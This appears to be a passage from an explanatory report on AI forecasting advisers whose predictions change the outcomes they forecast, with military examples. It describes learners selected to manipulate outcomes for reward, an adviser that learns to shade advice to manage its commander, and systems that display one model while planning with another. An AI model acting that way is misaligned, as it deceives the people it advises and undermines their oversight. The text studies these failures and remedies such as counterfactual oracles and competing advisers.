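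In one test, a program chose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raised its reward in that round by 0.5 but lowered its reward in the next round by 1. Training counted only the current round's reward, so the program should have learned to defect, and with a basic learning method it did. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate. Learners that had cooperated in the previous round were getting higher rewards when the selection took place, so more of them survived.

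Selection wasn't the only cause. Q-learning, a standard method that used no population, settled on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. The program rarely changed its move, so cooperation mostly followed cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection mostly followed defection, for −0.5. From this pattern, it wrongly learned that cooperating now earned more.

In a simulated news service, population-based training produced accurate click predictions sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, so a weak system could pass a safety test that a stronger one would fail. Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none stayed to benefit from its own changes. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in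 the news service.

An armed force could set up the same kind of selection by accident. Suppose it gives each of ten commands a different version of an adviser and each year keeps the versions with the best forecasting records. In the war example, versions that forecast extremes have an error of 0.1 and honest versions have an error of 0.25, so the force would keep the extreme ones. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes other ways to get the same result. A model might search through possible forecasts for the one with the best expected score, or it might learn from historical records alone and start steering events once it can affect them.

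### Why ordinary scores reward dishonest forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, such as squared error, a forecaster expects the best score when it reports its true belief. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues dropped that assumption and called a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after the forecast is published.

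Their simplest example is a bank run, like Merton's. A newspaper publishes a probability *p* that depositors will rush to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9). Three forecasts are honest, but none of them gets the best score:

| Published chance of a run | True chance after publication | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
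| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The score does not distinguish between the honest forecast under which the bank will probably survive and the one under which it will probably fail. It then rewards an exaggeration that makes failure even more likely.

*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post on which the paper is based, explains the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader. Suppose a trader owns 100 contracts that each pay $1 if war breaks out, and the chance of war is 50%. Buying one more contract for 52 cents would alarm people enough to raise the chance to 51%. The trader would lose a cent on average on the new contract but gain a cent on each of the other 100, so the trader buys it, and the price no longer reflects anyone's belief about the chance of war.

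Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes react to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is extreme. The error can be modest. According to the post, if each point added to the forecast moves the outcome by a quarter of a point, a forecaster scored with the common logarithmic rule can be off by up to about 5 percentage points.

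A specially designed score can make the error as small as the user likes when there are only two outcomes and the user knows a limit on the forecast's influence. But the stakes must rise exponentially across the range of probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. They also proved that no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small with three or more outcomes. Most crises have more than two, since a rival might concede, wait, launch a limited strike or go to war. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation, but it covers only yes-or-no predictions, and its model includes audits.

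### Forecasts for each action

One remedy is to have the adviser forecast the outcome of each action the user could take. In the war example, it would report a 90% chance of war if the user mobilises fully and a 10% chance if the user does not mobilise. Both forecasts are correct, and they are far more useful than a single self-consistent forecast of 50%.

This depends on the condition from the previous section, that the forecast affects the outcome only through the user's action. Boeken and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary for an analyst who knows only which variables affect which. If the rival can read the forecasts as well as watch the user, it could react in a way that makes every possible forecast wrong.

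Even when the condition holds, an adviser scored on accuracy can gain by exaggerating the danger of one option, as in the earlier disclosure example. Hudson shows that competition can remove this incentive. Two advisers make forecasts, and each receives its own accuracy score minus the other's. The user judges each option by the more favourable of the two forecasts. In the disclosure example, if one adviser falsely forecasts an 80% chance of attack with disclosure and the other honestly forecasts 50%, the user still discloses, because secrecy carries a 75% risk. The dishonest adviser has an average squared error of 0.34 and the honest one 0.25, so lying lowers the dishonest adviser's final score by 0.09. Neither adviser would gain by steering the user toward the predictable option, because both accuracy scores would improve by the same amount.

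Hudson's main proofs assume that both advisers know the true probabilities, and the experiments used a toy environment. Competition between advisers also gives weaker protection if forecasts affect events directly. Suppose two advisers forecast the chance of war, but both armies react only to the first. If the first adviser forecasts 100% and the second forecasts 50%, the chance of war becomes 90%. The first adviser's expected squared error is 0.10 and the second's is 0.25, so the first wins because its influence moved the chance of war closer to its own forecast.

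### An oracle that earns its reward when nobody listens

Researchers use the word "oracle" for an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, designed one that gains nothing from influencing its readers. Occasionally, at random, a mechanism hides the answer from everyone and an automatic system later scores it against what happened. Whenever people do read the answer, the reward is zero:

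reward = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*)

Here *I* is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, and *S* is a proper score for the answer *o* when the outcome is *F*. The best answer is the expected outcome in a world where nobody reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive disappears because outcomes in the world where people read the answer don't affect the reward.

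In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and its published forecast was also 6, it earned 7.8. The network learned to predict almost perfectly what companies would earn without a published forecast, but the companies with published forecasts then earned 30% more than it had predicted.

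For some warnings, the user needs a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. At the depot, the oracle would forecast attacks on 80% of nights because that is what happens without guards. The user would post guards, and the attacks would fall. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that anyone who asks an oracle about future risks wants self-defeating predictions like this one. It also proposes a version in which the answer goes unread only inside the oracle's planning model, so the user would get a warning every night. This version would also avoid the original design's delay, since that design yields fewer than four scored answers a year if one nightly forecast in a hundred goes unread.

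The oracle fails for the convoy because the ambusher keeps to the old habit when nobody reads its answer. The oracle is therefore designed to give the same forecast as an adviser that ignores the ambusher's response. An ambusher who merely believes that an adviser exists may also behave differently on days when the answer is hidden, so those days don't show what would happen without an adviser.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design limits the oracle to a short list of harmless answers. This leaves little room for persuasion, but they warn against questions where naming an outcome can make it likely. "Will the rival attack?" is such a question, and a one-word answer could start a mobilisation.

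### Rewards that ignore the adviser's effect

Training can also hold the outcome fixed while it adjusts the forecast, so that the system is rewarded for predicting events accurately but not for influencing them. *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, describes this approach, which resembles repeated retraining and leads to the stable forecasts of that theory.

Such forecasts are honest, but nobody has chosen among them. In the bank example, a first forecast of 59% would fall with each round until it reached 10%, while one of 61% would climb to 90%, so a sound bank's survival would depend on where the training happened to start. The protection can also fail if the developers then pick the best of several trained versions by their records in use, because this selection can restore the incentive that the training removed, as in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

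### When influence is the purpose

In the border example, the best advice worked by persuading the rival to stand down. An adviser trained to ignore its own effect would recommend patrols every night, like the response-blind adviser. The unread oracle would do no better, because it would forecast that the rival will mobilise, which is what the rival does when the user patrols every night.

The adviser can still forecast the rival's response to each action, provided that the "actions" include policies the rival can see. For example, it can report that the rival will mobilise if patrols go out every night and stand down if they go out on 49% of nights. The user can publish the patrol odds and keep the forecasts private, so that the rival reacts only to the policy. The adviser's reward can depend on the accuracy of these forecasts, with no bonus for a particular response from the rival. A person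 then decides which response to aim for.

This arrangement separates the adviser's influence on the adversary, which the user asked for, from its influence on the user's beliefs, which is a side effect. That side effect becomes a hazard when the adviser can gain from it.

### Advice shaded to manage the user

The training loop described earlier produced such a case. The adviser learned to recommend south every day because the commander overruled half of those recommendations. It came to use its recommendations to influence the commander's choice rather than to report which road was better.

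This works only while the commander keeps the habit of overruling the adviser. A new commander who trusts the adviser completely would send every convoy south, and an ambusher who noticed would reduce the gain to 0. Honesty would have done better from the start, because if the adviser explains how overruling reduces the gain and the commander stops, the convoy secures 4.44, the full value of the 4/9 mix, instead of 4. But training against a fixed model of the commander can't teach the adviser to do this, because explanations don't change how a fixed model behaves.

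A system can also show people one model and use another. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies institutions that do this to the people they make predictions about. In its loan example, the published model affects whether applicants repay, so publishing an exaggerated model makes repayment easier to predict. If the initial pattern and the applicants' reaction both have a strength of 0.2, a bank that publishes the model it uses can reduce its squared error to 0.183 at best, while a bank that publishes an extreme model and privately uses an accurate one reaches 0.09.

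An army might want to deceive an enemy this way, but an adviser that shows its user one forecast and plans with another has the same advantage over the user. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also let the institution count the harm from its deception as a loss to itself, perhaps because it feared for its reputation. They found that such self-imposed limits did not protect people well enough and recommended regulation. An outside reviewer could compare the forecasts an adviser displays with the ones it uses to plan.

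### Small errors about the enemy

In the war example, an adviser that correctly models the reaction forecasts 50%. If it slightly overrates how strongly mobilisation raises the chance of war, using 0.85 instead of 0.8, the forecast that seems self-consistent becomes 0.1/0.15, or about 67%. The user mobilises accordingly, and the true chance of war rises from 50% to 63%. An equal error in the other direction would lower it to 42%.

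The mistake would be hard to detect from the record. The adviser forecast a 67% chance of war and war came 63% of the time, which looks like good forecasting. Detecting the gap would take more than 1,600 crises, by the same standards as in the earlier sample-size calculation. Checking the forecast's accuracy therefore can't show that the adviser has made war more likely, because the forecast itself raised the rate of war almost to the level it predicted.

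A cruder error can be even harder to detect. If an adviser believes that the rival at the border will mobilise whatever the user does, its own advice keeps making that belief look correct. To test it, the user would have to hold back visibly until the rival had time to notice, and would receive a payoff of 0 on each night that the rival stayed mobilised. Few commanders in a real crisis would accept that to test a belief. The rival may also have an adviser that believes the same about the user. Each side would then treat the other's precautions as evidence for its belief, much as the models in Payne's simulated crises treated accidents as aggression.

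### Reasoning too layered to check

An adviser's explanation can be clear at every step but impossible to verify. For example, the best road for a convoy can depend on whether the ambusher reasons two steps ahead or three. An explanation based on either assumption sounds sensible, and a commander with ten minutes to decide has little basis for choosing between them. If a recommendation depends on five independent assumptions about what each side expects, and each is 90% likely to be right, there is only a 59% chance that all five are right.

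Some advice is easy to check even if the reasoning behind it is not. A commander can confirm with two multiplications that the 4/9 mix yields the same average wherever the ambush is. The commander needs the right payoffs to do this, but no theory of how the ambusher thinks. Such guarantees are weaker when the two sides' interests partly overlap. The user at the border can verify that a rival with the stated payoffs prefers to stand down when patrols go out on 49% of nights, but cannot verify that the rival has those payoffs.

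### Should people keep this reasoning for themselves?

These dangers are a reason to limit the software to prediction and have human strategists work out how the enemy will react to the user's plans. A bluff, a threat or a visible act of restraint can commit a government, and an officer or minister can be held accountable for it in a way that software cannot. Strategists may also know things that no record contains, such as a private assurance from the other side's ambassador. An adviser that doesn't model its own influence also has fewer ways to use that influence on its user.

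An adviser that doesn't model the adversary's response still influences the adversary, but nobody accounts for that influence. If it always recommends the north road, the ambush moves there, and if it recommends patrols every night, the rival stays mobilised.

A commander could correct for this by hand. If the adviser always recommends "north", the commander could achieve the best mix by overruling it at random five days in nine. But working out that mix means solving the whole problem, so the adviser contributes nothing. People probably would not do this reliably either. Subjects in the experiments on strategic reasoning reasoned about one and a half steps deep on average, and staff who receive ten plans in eight seconds have no time to think through the enemy's reply to each.

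To remain responsible for a plan, people need to see which effects on the adversary it relies on, even if they don't do all of this reasoning themselves. The earlier plan, for example, was to send empty lorries south for a week as a decoy. If the payoff table includes only cargo, losing an empty lorry counts as no loss. An officer who sees only the day's route has no reason to object, and would need to see its purpose as well to know to ask about the danger to the drivers.
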